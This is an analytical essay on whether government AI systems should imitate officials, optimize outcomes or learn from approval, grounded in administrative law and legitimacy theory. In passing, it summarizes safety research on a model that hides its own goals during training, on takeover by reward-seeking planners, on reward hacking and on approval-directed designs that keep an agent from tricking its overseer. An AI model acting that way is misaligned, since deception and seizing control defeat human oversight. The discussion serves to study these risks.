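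The argument supports using the grounds the legislature picked, which may not be the ones a caseworker would find natural. It also leaves open whether a copy of an official inherits the official's authority. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) ask why Magistrate Smith may set someone's bail conditions and Joe may not. Even if Joe could predict every ruling Smith would make, including the reasons, he would have no authority to set bail. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that automation often creates a new power relation, because outside suppliers make policy choices when they design a system or because the system changes what the official can do. That relation needs its own justification, which matching the official's reasoning doesn't provide.

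Stone and Mittelstadt find that existing theories of legitimate power don't readily fit automated systems. Consent has to be informed and voluntary, but few people understand these systems, and someone who needs a hardship grant has nowhere else to apply. Public reason, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls, justifies power by principles that no reasonable person would reject. It may work for the basics of a constitution, but it doesn't settle detailed questions, such as how many people a court should be willing to detain needlessly to prevent one more crime. How heavily a grant system should weigh need against gain looks like another such question.

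They are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorization. Under this approach, institutions that give citizens roughly equal influence decide who holds a power and what its limits are, and experts can then make the technical choices. Legislatures already regulate insurers this way, licensing them and forbidding discrimination without setting individual premiums.

A legislature could authorize either kind of system by passing a new statute. Until it does, reproducing the official's reasoning seems to have the better claim, because it stays closest to the grounds in the existing statute.

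### Reasons the public can check

Lazar's main argument concerns publicity, and runs roughly as follows:

1. When people use power to govern others and the stakes are high, they must use it in the right way and have the right to use it.
2. They don't meet those standards unless the governed can find out that they do.
3. The governed can find out only if those in power can explain how decisions came about and who made them.

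So those who govern must be able to explain their decisions. The controversial step is the claim that power must be *visibly* legitimate to be legitimate at all. Lazar defends it by imagining a town where a computer picks 100 litter constables at random and notifies them in secret, and nobody keeps a record. One of them then orders you to pick up some litter that you didn't drop. Neither you nor any bystander can establish that this person is a constable, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority. Similarly, on this view, if you can't tell whether officials are treating you as an equal, you don't stand in a relation of equality with them.

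Lazar thinks officials owe these explanations mainly to the political community, and only secondarily to the person whose case it was. An applicant who was rightly refused a grant may have little to complain about, but if the agency used an unauthorized method, everyone else in the community has a complaint because they share a right to determine how public power is used. The explanation should let a reasonably competent citizen see which rules the system applied, what data went into it, whether it treated like cases alike and whether a trivial change in the data would have flipped the result. It doesn't have to cover the inner workings of a model.

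A common reply is that accuracy matters more, since most people would take a drug that works better over one that doctors can explain better. Lazar answers that medicine has features that government often lacks: researchers can test the drug in randomized trials, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors want what their patients want. Nobody can run such a trial on pre-trial detention or observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Lazar's answer is weaker for hardship grants, because an agency that can't fund every eligible applicant could award some grants by lottery and count how many applicants have stable housing six months later. But it is less clear why applicants should trust the agency, particularly if it is trying to save money.

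Another reply is that human officials can't explain themselves either, since people often invent their reasons after deciding. Lazar rejects this pessimistic view of human reasoning, and points out that, without looking into anyone's private motives, an institution can show what procedure it followed, what evidence it used and who had authority to decide.

The harder problem is that an optimizer may also satisfy the publicity requirement. Lazar accepts that explaining a decision system can be enough, without explaining each decision. Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) takes a similar view, although it uses "legitimacy" as sociologists do, to mean that people accept a power as rightful. Where an agency can't explain every output, Abiri suggests that it publish stable principles stating the model's aims and limits, send short letters of reasons when the consequences are serious,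 and offer a predictable way to have a decision reviewed.

Citizens can understand and object to an optimizer's principle, such as "We fund whoever's chance of stable housing would rise most." An imitator trained on old files may follow no principle that anyone could publish. But the optimizer's principle is short only because it leaves out how the system estimates each person's gain, which may depend on thousands of correlations. The demand for publicity therefore counts against any system whose grounds nobody can state, including many imitators.

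### What agencies are for

The US Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress, yet agencies make binding rules and decide individual cases. The usual defence is that the world is too complicated for Congress to manage in detail, while agencies can build up expertise and respond flexibly. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) argues that an agency gives up this justification for its power when it hands its decisions to software it doesn't understand.

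Their leading example is a programme in Arkansas that provides home care to disabled people. Nurses used to visit and assess how much care each person needed. In 2016 the state replaced their assessments with an algorithm, hoping to save money. It cut an amputee's hours because he had no "foot problems", and some severely disabled people went for hours without food, medicine or help to reach a toilet. In court, officials admitted that they didn't know how the system worked. The agency and its partners also admitted that they had missed errors the claimants found, and had often lacked the expertise to find them. The court ordered the state to stop using the system.

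Calo and Citron describe a different failure in Colorado, where a benefits system contained more than 900 rules that had never gone through public rulemaking. One rule made staff ask applicants whether they were beggars, which no law required.

Stone and Mittelstadt specifically criticize this argument. They point out that being far better than a friend at managing the friend's money wouldn't entitle you to manage it. Expertise affects how well someone uses power, but it doesn't explain why they should have it. This criticism is right about expertise in general, but it may not apply to Calo and Citron's argument. On their account, Congress confers the power because of the delegate's expertise. A delegate who no longer meets the terms of a delegation has a problem, even if meeting those terms could never have conferred the power by itself.

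A more awkward objection is that the argument can favour optimizers. If expertise justifies agencies, a system that is much better than any caseworker at predicting who will keep a home seems to add to that justification. Calo and Citron largely accept this. They want agencies to adopt technology that strengthens the case for having agencies, and object to technology that weakens it. In Arkansas, a model trained to imitate the nurses from thousands of their old assessments might have made fewer absurd decisions. But if officials had understood it no better than the system they used, they would have been just as unable to defend it in court.

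### Officials who answer for what they do

In a democracy, caseworkers answer to senior officials, who answer to elected politicians. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that a bureaucracy's legitimacy depends on this chain, and that the chain depends on everyone in it being a moral agent, someone we can hold responsible. To be held responsible in practice, a person has to respond to penalties. Caseworkers do, because they want promotion, need their salaries and fear prison, but software has no such motives. If an agency treats its software as the decision-maker, nobody is responsible, and the agency has created what Schmitz and Bryson call an "ethics sink".

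Schmitz and Bryson think moral agency also matters for stewardship, the work of keeping public institutions able to serve people over the long term. No set of instructions covers every case, so officials have to interpret them. Officials also differ in moral outlook, and Schmitz and Bryson follow the political theorist Bernardo Zacka in thinking these differences are useful. Officials with different outlooks correct each other, and some will question an instruction or blow the whistle. Putting the same system in every office, however good the software, could remove that variety and leave the bureaucracy less able to resist a government with extreme policies.

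This argument counts against AI that imitates officials as much as against AI that optimizes outcomes. Nobody can discipline an imitator. If it always makes the officers' usual choice, it no longer reflects their disagreements. Drawing at random from the officers' choices could preserve those disagreements, but the imitator would still never refuse an improper order. The argument supports keeping officials and gives no reason to think a copy of them is an adequate substitute.

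Schmitz and Bryson would allow agencies to use AI as a tool if humans remain accountable, the staff who use it can verify that it is working properly, and it harms neither legitimacy nor stewardship. Under those conditions, reproducing the official's reasoning has an indirect advantage, because an official who has to answer for a decision needs reasons they could defend. They can defend it by citing the model's predicted gain of 0.35 only if they can also explain why that gain should settle the matter.

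### Delegates who know more than their overseers

AI alignment researchers worry about systems that are more capable than their overseers and may pursue goals their overseers didn't intend. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that governments have long had delegates like this. Agencies know more about their fields than the legislators who create them or the judges who review them. They can also drift from their mandates because of internal pressures or capture by the industry they regulate. Administrative law is meant to let agencies use their expertise while limiting the damage they can do with it.

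Caputo describes several of administrative law's methods. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and must be extremely explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. Agencies must usually let the people affected comment on a proposed rule. They must also give their true reasons for acting, not plausible ones they thought of later. Courts then take a "hard look" at whether the agency gave reasons and considered the whole record. In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court noticed that the regulator had never considered requiring airbags, and a judge can notice that without knowing whether airbags are worth their cost.

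The paper is about using AI to help govern AI, for example to set the threshold at which a company must examine a new system's risks comprehensively. Caputo suggests that an AI could do the technical research under clear guidance and propose a threshold, which an accountable human might then accept or reject. Similarly, overseers of hardship grants who can't tell whether a decision was the best one can still check the considerations behind it, provided the system was built to weigh lawful ones.

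That works only if the reasons the system gives are the real reasons for its decisions. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) warns that methods for explaining AI outputs are often unreliable and fail to capture the real reasons for them. If so, a system that writes excellent legal reasons could be harder to oversee than an optimizer with a published objective, because people would be reassured by reasons that didn't explain its decisions. Caputo hopes that researchers will eventually learn more about why an AI system acted than courts learn about a human agency, and that AI might then make government better than human-run agencies can. But Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and says that in many areas administrative law doesn't fit the problems of AI.

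The analogy is also limited because these methods can control any kind of delegate. A legislature could give an optimizer an intelligible principle, and a court could take a hard look at the record of how officials chose its objective. The analogy therefore gives clearer support for exposing reasons to review than for making them resemble a human's.

### Learning from law, and from officials who break it

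Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, proposes that law should be a "coach", a source of examples for AI to learn from, as well as the "umpire" people usually think of, which penalizes bad behaviour by an AI system or its developer. Suppose you ask an AI assistant to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, for a night when the Indianapolis 500 has pushed the price to $1,000. It could book the room or find an equally good and much cheaper one in neighbouring Indianapolis. Lawyers have worked for centuries on this problem of acting for others under incomplete instructions, and have developed duties of loyalty and rules for interpreting requests.

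Boeglin argues that law is good material for teaching AI because real disputes have tested and reshaped it, and because in a democracy it has a stronger claim to public acceptance than any rival set of norms. Boeglin adds that developers can train models on law, since statutes and judgments exist in writing, along with established methods for applying them to new facts.

Kolt, Boeglin, Lazar and colleagues call this field legal alignment. One branch would have AI systems follow the content of legal rules. Another, more relevant here, would adapt the methods lawyers use when the rules don't settle a case, such as drawing analogies with decided cases or interpreting a rule in light of principles like fairness. For example, a hardship applicant might have a home but be unable to sleep there safely because a violent ex-partner knows the address. An imitator would predict what officers usually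 did with similar files. An optimizer might classify the applicant as stably housed and therefore having little to gain. A system that reasoned like a lawyer would look at how earlier decisions treated people in danger at home, and at why the legislature made officers consider severity of need.

Such a system would follow the law, which often means departing from how officials actually reason. The agriculture minister in *Padfield* and the safety regulator in *State Farm* both departed from lawful reasoning and were challenged in court. Most bad decisions are never challenged, so nothing in the records distinguishes them from the others, and a system that imitates officials learns from them too.

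Changing whose reasoning the system copies doesn't solve this. Frazier and Reddie (2026), in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, propose testing models for government use against panels of ordinary people, chosen at random, who study hypothetical cases and give their conclusions and reasons. A model that reached the panel's conclusion for reasons the panel rejected would score lower than one that matched the panel on both. But Frazier and Reddie concede that their test rewards similarity to the panel rather than quality. Where the public is mistaken, a model scores higher for making the same mistake than for reasoning its way to a better answer. Any test that scores a model by its resemblance to officials has the same problem.

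Training on law avoids copying officials' bad habits, but it can't settle every case. Kolt and colleagues describe legal alignment as a "lower bound" that other methods must supplement. The hardship statute requires the officer to consider need but, under the *Tesco* rule, leaves its weight to the officer. A system could therefore reason flawlessly about the law and still have no basis for choosing between funding A and B. It would also need weights, which have to come from officials, the legislature or somebody's view of what the programme should achieve. Kolt and colleagues also thought that AI systems could not yet make the complex normative judgements that good legal analogies require, though they expected progress.

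### What no human would seek

The remaining argument is about safety, and it was originally made about the survival of humanity. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they had it. A system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a human, which training makes less likely. Reinforcement learning lacks this protection because it trains a system to be as competent as possible at getting reward, and a sufficiently competent long-term planner might find that taking control helps it get more.

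The same argument applies, though less dramatically, to a benefits office. An optimizer may find ways to raise its score that would never occur to a caseworker. An AI trained to imitate the caseworker would use them only if it imitated the caseworker inaccurately.

However, caseworkers pursue goals, and a system that predicts them may need to pursue goals too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that anything able to simulate a human planning how to achieve a goal must itself contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that making a plan is different from carrying it out. The imitator would use the plan to predict what the person does next, and making that prediction would not cause it to act on the plan.

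The AI researcher David Krueger suggested that training an AI to imitate a human might instead teach it to achieve the human's goal as well as possible, because that is often a simpler idea than achieving it as a human would. Cohen and Hutter think this confuses ordinary competence with ruthless pursuit of a goal. They argue that even very thorough human effort looks nothing like seizing control of the world to ensure success, and that a capable imitator could tell the two apart.

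Cohen and Hutter also consider a worry adapted from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on reinforcement learning. A part of the model with its own goals might imitate people faithfully during training to avoid being changed, then pursue those goals later. They reply that during training such a part would do nothing except allow the honest imitation to run, so further training should gradually remove it or replace it with something simpler. They admit that this argument is not conclusive and that some model designs complicate it.

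These replies are fairly persuasive about world domination but much less so about ordinary human ambition. Officials protect their departments and try to enlarge their budgets, and an accurate imitator might learn to do the same. The safety argument also applies only to systems that developers train solely by imitation. Most language models go through reinforcement learning afterwards, so Cohen and Hutter's argument probably doesn't cover a model that an agency buys to stand in for its caseworkers.

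## The case for optimizing outcomes directly

For every hundred pairs like A and B, a system that always makes the officers' usual choice leaves fifteen fewer people in stable housing than an optimizer does. People who favour outcome optimization think this matters more than whether the agency reasoned in a familiar way, because the legislature created the grant to prevent homelessness. Those fifteen people are unlikely to complain, since nobody can tell which of the unsuccessful applicants they are.

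*Padfield* already requires officials to use a power for its intended purpose. But an official can satisfy that rule by sincerely pursuing the purpose, even if another method would have served it much better. Supporters of optimization think this isn't enough when the agency could find out which decisions achieve the purpose.

### Comparing the system with the office it would replace

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, start from the failings of human officials, who get tired, forget things and favour evidence for what they already believe. American judges' sentences vary with the defendant's race, and decisions on disability benefits differ markedly from one official to the next. Training and supervising many people to decide alike is expensive and may not work, whereas an agency that finds a bias in a shared algorithm may be able to fix it once for everybody.

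By some estimates, machine learning could reduce jailing before trial by up to 42% with no rise in crime, and could increase the number of water-pollution violators that regulators identify by as much as 600%. Pollution inspection is close to an ideal case for optimizing outcomes, because everyone agrees that inspectors should find violations, a visit usually shows whether there is one, and an unnecessary visit does a factory little harm.

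Coglianese and Lai also describe the *Challenger* explosion and the Bay of Pigs invasion, and say that human limitations are almost enough on their own to justify using AI. That goes too far, because they don't claim that AI would have prevented either disaster, and showing that people make mistakes doesn't show that a machine would make fewer. Their practical advice in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022) is more careful. They tell officials to decide case by case, after checking that the task suits machine learning and that the system would demonstrably improve on present arrangements, which a flawed system can do if the office it replaces is more flawed.

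Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, report that algorithms generally outperform people at forecasting and at choosing the option that best serves a specified goal, although many people still prefer a human to decide. How useful this is to a public body depends heavily on who specifies the goal and how.

### An objective that people can argue about

Developers must give an optimizer its goal as a formula rather than an instruction like "do what's best for applicants", and supporters of optimization regard this as an advantage. Congress must give an agency an intelligible principle to follow, but the principle can be very loose, and courts have accepted "public interest, convenience, and necessity". Coglianese and Lai point out that a machine-learning system needs a far clearer goal than that and argue that this precision could make government more accountable.

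For the hardship grant, the formula might be

$$\text{score} = \text{gain} + r \times \text{need},$$

where $r$ is how much need counts relative to gain, and A gets the money if it is above 0.5. If the department proposes 0.4, a charity for rough sleepers can object that the figure is too low. A legislator can ask the department to rerun last year's applications at 0.6 and publish how many grants would have gone to someone else.

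Nobody can debate an officer's private weighting, because the officer may not know what it is, may change it from day to day, and would probably describe it as looking at all the circumstances. Coglianese suggests in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* that algorithms' mathematical properties might make them more faithful agents of democratic institutions.

Having to choose a number can also cause problems. Coglianese and Lehr (2017) concede in *Regulating by Robot* that the most consequential regulatory decisions involve value judgements that are hard to translate into a formula, and that people who agree on a general aim may not agree on how to specify it. A department that had to agree on $r$ before paying out any money might never pay any. But leaving $r$ unstated doesn't resolve the disagreement, because officers in neighbouring towns still apply different values, such as 0.4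 and 0.6, without the applicants finding out.

Coglianese and Lehr also worry that if senior officials leave the programming to a junior analyst, the analyst may make choices with far-reaching effects without anyone realising. The formula would be explicit, but the people who answer to the public would not have chosen it.

### What an agency would have to show a court

Publishing the formula doesn't explain why a particular applicant received a particular score. Bell (2021) notes that even the creator of a machine-learning system may be unable to explain a result in terms of cause and effect. Coglianese and Lehr (2019), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, argue that an agency can still pass the American test for arbitrary and capricious action.

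They distinguish two kinds of transparency. "Fishbowl" transparency lets the public see what the government is doing and what information it holds, while "reasoned" transparency requires the government to explain why it acted. They then imagine an agency with a perfect fishbowl, where anyone can inspect the data and the source code. Would the remaining difficulty of putting the model's workings into ordinary words make its use unlawful? They think almost certainly not, for reasons that go roughly as follows:

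1. The court reviews the agency's decision to design and rely on the system. Courts have never demanded a complete account of what went on in officials' heads, so they don't need one of what goes on inside a model.
2. The agency reveals and justifies the outcome it chose to predict and the formula that the training optimizes. Both involve trade-offs, which it must defend by reference to factors the statute allows. If it is making a rule, it must also answer significant public comments.
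3. The agency discloses the input variables. When a decision concerns an individual, it also gives that person the data it holds about them, so that they can correct mistakes.
4. The agency validates the system, meaning that it tests whether the system performs as intended and achieves the objective. One way is to measure its errors on cases that developers kept out of the training.
5. The agency shows that the software is working properly and that staff are using it as intended.
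6. The court asks whether the agency made a clear error of judgement in any of this, and normally defers to it on technical questions.

Under this approach, the department would have to defend measuring housing at six months and setting $r$ at 0.4, but it would not have to explain to the court why the model estimated A's gain at 0.20.

Coglianese and Lehr draw support from *Alaska v. Lubchenco* (2011), a federal case about beluga whales in Alaska's Cook Inlet. The National Marine Fisheries Service had declared the whales endangered on the basis of a statistical model, which it tested in more than 10,000 trial runs. The version it considered most realistic gave a 26% risk of extinction within 100 years and a 70% risk within 300. Alaska complained that the agency hadn't explained why it relied on that version out of 31 possible ones. The court upheld the decision without asking why the model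 performed well, because independent scientists had reviewed the model, it fitted the observed decline, and Alaska had no better method to offer.

The case is good evidence that courts will accept forecasts they can't fully follow, but weaker evidence about decisions on people's applications. The Endangered Species Act required the agency to rely solely on the best available data, so its task was mostly forecasting. The hardship statute also requires the officer to consider severity of need, which even an accurate forecast of gain doesn't take into account.

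Coglianese and Lehr also compare a validated algorithm to a thermometer. An inspector who penalizes a business for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate and was used properly, but not how it works. But the food rule specifies a temperature, and a second thermometer can check the first in the same fridge. No one can check A's predicted gain this way, because A either gets the grant or doesn't. The department can establish only that people with similar predictions gained about that much on average.

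Courts may also defer less than expected. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of statutes, although it still defers in some other areas, such as environmental analysis (Caputo, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, 2026). An agency's testing of an AI is therefore probably safer from challenge than the objective it gives the AI. If a judge thinks the phrase "to prevent homelessness" settles which applicants should come first, the judge will decide the matter without deferring to the department.

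An agency can also lose in court because its algorithm is secret. In 2017 a federal court in Texas let Houston teachers pursue a claim that their school district had denied them due process by rating them with a supplier's secret algorithm. Coglianese and Lehr don't expect secrecy to be a common obstacle, because an algorithm's objective is the government's own goal and so will rarely be a trade secret.

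### Strange grounds and better results

Coglianese and Lehr think existing law can accommodate AI that optimizes outcomes. John Zerilli, who writes on law and AI, argues in Just Security's *Process Rights and the Automation of Public Services through AI* that some of the law should change.

Zerilli would leave people to choose the principle by which an agency allocates a benefit. Once they have chosen, Zerilli expects automated procedures that optimize for that principle to do better than humans alone almost every time, sometimes on very odd grounds. When the AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it played a move that observers found very unlike a human's. Courts can strike down public decisions as unreasonable, and they judge reasonableness by human standards. Zerilli argues that a machine's recommendation shouldn't be invalidated just because it is strange by those standards.

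Strange choices are easier to accept in Go than in a benefits office. Observers could forgive the move because AlphaGo won the match, but a benefits office has to wait months to learn how its choices turned out. In the meantime, an odd ground for a decision may be a sign that the model has learned a quirk in the data. The agency would be unwise to ignore that sign unless it had tested the system very well.

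Zerilli also questions the rule that officials may not in effect hand their decisions to a machine. A system may become so much better than the officials working with it that they usually make things worse when they intervene, and a rule requiring them to intervene would then harm the public. Zerilli applies the same reasoning to the rule against fettering discretion. That rule protects people from rigidity, the tendency of machine judgement to treat different cases alike, but not from noise, the tendency of human judgement to treat like cases differently. Zerilli thinks the rule may become counterproductive, and that relaxing it would sacrifice a little individual justice for a little more equality.

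Whether a rigid system is better than inconsistent officers depends on how many people each would hurt and how badly. Suppose two hundred people lose a home each year because officers are inconsistent, and five would lose one under a rigid system. The rigid system then seems to do less harm. But one of the five may be an applicant whose violent ex-partner knows their address, and that applicant could be injured or killed.

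Zerilli would replace these rules with law that concentrates on how public bodies buy and validate technology. This would involve documents certifying a system's origin and performance, disclosure of any commercial interests, and an assessment of the system's likely effects on people in the setting where the agency will use it. Zerilli suspects the values behind the old rights would survive in this new form, but calls that conjecture.

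### Procedure as a substitute for trust

Caputo's 2026 article argues that administrative law relies heavily on procedure because officials' decisions are hard to check directly. Officials have aims of their own, such as promotion, political causes or an easier day, and nobody can see which aim produced a decision. Judges often can't assess the substance of the decision either. During the deliberations over *Chevron*, a 1984 case about air pollution, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." The law therefore requires agencies to keep records and give reasons. On Caputo's account, many of these requirements exist to detect officials who are pursuing the wrong goals, because no human official can guarantee their own motives.

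The substitute takes a lot of time and work. Caputo gives the example of a recent American air-quality standard, where the regulator spent three years, received 700,000 public comments and wrote a 200-page explanation to change one number.

AI might make some of this procedure unnecessary. Developers can shape a system's objectives more directly than an employer can shape an employee's, and researchers can examine a model's internal workings in ways they can't examine a brain. If these methods could reliably show that a system pursued the statute's objectives and relied only on lawful considerations, overseers could worry less about paperwork. Caputo calls this speculative. Training can go wrong, for instance through reward hacking, and current methods give only limited insight into large models. Public comment and hearings would still have some value because they let people take part in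 government.

Caputo's more practical proposals don't depend on that research. One is a Model and System Dossier, which would extend the official record of a decision to cover the AI behind it. For the hardship grant, the dossier would state whether the system decides or only recommends, and whether officers ever overrule it. It would also cover the training data, the error rates for different groups, any attempts to make the system fail, and how the department plans to notice if performance declines. It would name the official responsible and list what the supplier won't disclose. A system that sorts incoming mail would need a much less detailed dossier.

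Caputo's "material-model-change trigger" would require an agency to update the dossier, give notice and explain the likely effects whenever a change to a model significantly altered its results, its reasoning or how different groups fared. If the change amounted to a new rule, the agency would also have to follow the usual process for amending rules. For example, a retrained disability-benefits model might switch from relying on work history to relying mainly on medical evidence, while its overall approval rate stayed the same. Without notice, claimants would keep sending the wrong documents.

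Courts would then practise what Caputo calls "deference to audit". If an agency had completed the dossier and tested and monitored the system, and independent auditors had verified that it met set standards, judges would presume that the technical part of the agency's decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests missed, but not by asserting that AI is untrustworthy. Caputo prefers this to requiring an explanation of each decision, because an agency can give a plausible explanation of an output without knowing what produced it.

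The proposal depends on cheap audits. Caputo accepts that if their cost rises in step with the systems' complexity, the dossier will become one more layer of procedure and the proposal will fail.

Caputo thinks AI should clarify value-laden trade-offs and leave the decision to people, so Caputo is not a straightforward supporter of outcome optimization either. Caputo also warns of "values laundering", in which a system's apparent neutrality hides a political choice. Choosing $r$ is a political choice of this kind, even though awarding hardship grants looks like routine casework. Caputo's approach would let a system apply $r$ across thousands of cases only after people had set it openly.

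### Policy made by purchase

These proposals need an agency that knows what its system is optimizing, and many agencies have not known. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) describes the case of Eric Loomis, who challenged Wisconsin's use of COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, in sentencing. The state said that men and women received the same assessment but that each offender was compared with a group of their own gender. In 2017 the US government's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the use of gender in such tools was a serious constitutional question, but advised it not to hear the case because it was unclear how COMPAS took gender into account. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that Wisconsin had ever discussed the matter, and conclude that the state left the choice to the supplier.

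They also cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who asked 42 agencies in 23 states for records about six algorithmic programs. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County, supplied its algorithm and details of how developers had built it. Most agencies had no record of what problem the model was supposed to solve or how they would measure success.

Mulligan and Bamberger argue that an agency makes policy when it chooses what to optimize, what to predict, which data to use and how staff will work with the system. In the United States, agencies usually make these choices under purchasing rules, which cover matters like price and fair bidding and generally let only a disappointed bidder sue. Mulligan and Bamberger want experts and the public to deliberate about these choices first. They also want "contestable design", systems that expose their value-laden settings and bring people back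 in to reconsider them.

Coglianese and Lehr can accept most of this, since an agency that doesn't know its system's objective can't justify it and so fails their test. But their conclusion is then much less reassuring than it sounded. Although an explicit objective can be debated in public, hardly any of the agencies in the study could have started that debate. Often the supplier had picked the objective, so it wasn't the government's own goal in any useful sense.

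Caputo's dossier would help here, because someone would have to write down the system's purpose before an agency relied on it. Zerilli also wants public law to apply to purchasing, but certificates of efficacy can't replace asking the public what the system should be effective at. Proper deliberation would be a lot of work, because US federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact", as Caputo notes.

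### Several purposes and one formula

Critics can fairly say that an optimizer needs a rate of exchange, $r$, between need and gain, and that the hardship statute never set one. Even a well-run public debate might not produce a defensible value of $r$.

The optimizer's defenders can fairly reply that an officer who chooses between A and B also trades need against gain, and that the *Tesco* rule lets the official decide how much weight each gets. On this view, the formula only shows how the agency is using a power it already had.

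However, an officer's choice between two applicants implies a rate for that pair only. The same officer might give need more weight when a newborn is involved, and less when an applicant has relatives nearby, without being inconsistent. A single $r$ can't represent these differences. Developers could add terms to the formula, or a rule that the agency never passes over anyone whose prospects fall below some floor. But someone has to foresee each circumstance that calls for an addition, and a formula with thirty terms is much harder for the public to debate than one with two. Making the objective explicit therefore helps less as it matches the statute's aims more closely.

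The case for optimizing outcomes is strongest where a statute has one dominant, measurable purpose, as in the search for water polluters. It is weaker for grants like this one, where much of the official's job is to decide how the statute's purposes fit together.

### The average and the applicant

A system for judging disability claims might get 8 in 100 wrong, while the officials it replaced got 15 in 100 wrong. Someone whose claim the system rejected could believe both figures and still want to know whether their own claim was decided wrongly.

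Defenders can reply that more people had reason to ask that question under the old arrangements. They can also offer the applicant information to use. Coglianese and Lehr would have the agency disclose the data it used about the person, the system's error rate, and proof that the software ran correctly. They add that researchers are developing methods to identify which facts about a person led to a prediction, though they don't think the law requires agencies to use these methods. But they concede in *Regulating by Robot* that an individual can't be expected to search effectively for an algorithm's weaknesses, even with a lawyer, and they recommend that agencies bring in neutral statistical experts.

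Engstrom and Ho (2019), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose a continuing check called prospective benchmarking, in which an agency sets aside a random sample of cases for humans to decide and compares the results with the machine's. Without such a check, the comparison with human officials goes out of date soon after the machine takes over. The results are still averages, but they can show where people and the machine tend to disagree, and an agency could look in those cases for facts the machine is missing.

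Even a low error rate does not resolve the case of the applicant with the violent ex-partner, because the form did not record the danger. An officer who can override the score could take that danger into account, but if Zerilli is right, officers with that power may eventually do more harm than good overall. The department could check by following the applicants whose scores officers overrode, if it could compare them with similar applicants whose scores stood.

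## Training a system on approval of its reasoning

In approval-based training, officers rate what the system proposes to do, and why, before anyone knows how the case will turn out. This uses their judgement earlier than an override does, since an officer can only override a score after the system has produced it. Supporters hope that a system trained this way could make better decisions than the officers themselves, without optimizing for a measured result.

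Developers of language models already use a cruder compromise between copying officers and optimizing outcomes, one that needs no ratings. Its limits help explain why collecting approval ratings could be worth the extra effort.

### A dial between copying and optimizing

Let $\pi_0(a)$ be the probability that officers take action $a$. In the hardship grant example it is 0.8 for funding A and 0.2 for funding B. Let $R(a)$ be the reward for each action, here the gain in the applicant's chance of stable housing, 0.20 for A and 0.35 for B. Developers can train the system to earn reward while charging it for departing from the officers' habits:

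$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_a \pi(a)R(a)\; -\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. It is zero when the system matches the officers exactly, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't raise the total, so $R(a) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$ must have the same value for every action. Rearranging gives

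$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{R(a)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, A's term is $0.8 \times e^{2} \approx 5.91$ and B's is $0.2 \times e^{3.5} \approx 6.62$, so the system funds B with probability $6.62/12.53 \approx 0.53$.

| $\beta$ | Chance that the system funds B | Extra people in stable housing per 100 pairs, compared with making no grants |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (copies the officers' frequencies) | 0.20 | 23.0 |
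| 1 | 0.23 | 23.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 27.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.83 | 32.5 |
| Close to 0 (optimizes) | 1.00 | 35.0 |

An action that officers never take keeps a probability of zero at every setting, because zero times anything is zero. The system will therefore take no improper actions if officers never take any. But if officers follow an unlawful practice in one case in twenty and the measure rewards it, the system will follow it more often than they do.

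Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) point out in *MONA* that this kind of distance is not directly related to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. They add that the right strength for the penalty is difficult to find, especially if nobody can detect the reward hacking it is meant to prevent. A further problem for a public body is that the penalty depends on how often the system funds B, not why, so it penalizes funding B equally whether the reason is good or terrible.

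### Asking the overseer first

In 2014, Christiano proposed rewarding approval instead. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a machine called Arthur estimates how highly a human called Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur would fund B if it predicted that Hugh, after thinking hard about both applicants, would rate that choice higher.

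Arthur might come to surpass Hugh because Arthur aims at the judgement Hugh would reach after considering a decision at length, which Hugh may never have had time to do. A caseworker with forty files to clear before Friday makes worse decisions than the same caseworker with an afternoon for each, and an imitator learns from the hurried decisions.

Christiano's motive was safety. Arthur needs only a good rating from Hugh, unlike a machine that pursues objectives of its own. The design is meant to keep Arthur from tricking Hugh into giving a good rating. It uses the rating Hugh would give now, before Arthur has done anything, when Hugh is undeceived and would rate "trick Hugh" very low.

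Critics replied that learning people's goals is easier and more powerful than learning which actions they approve of. In Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?*, Christiano answers that an approval-directed system can do both, because it can use inverse reinforcement learning to infer what officers value and earn approval for acting on it. It could also treat the inferred values as only an approximation and depart from them whenever it predicted that people would object. For example, a system that had learned to favour applicants with the most to gain could make an exception for the applicant whose violent ex-partner knows the address.

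Ratings take a lot of effort to collect, but Christiano thinks the system would need only enough to confirm a few ideas, such as "the overseer approves of actions that lead to desired outcomes". It could learn the rest by observing what people do.

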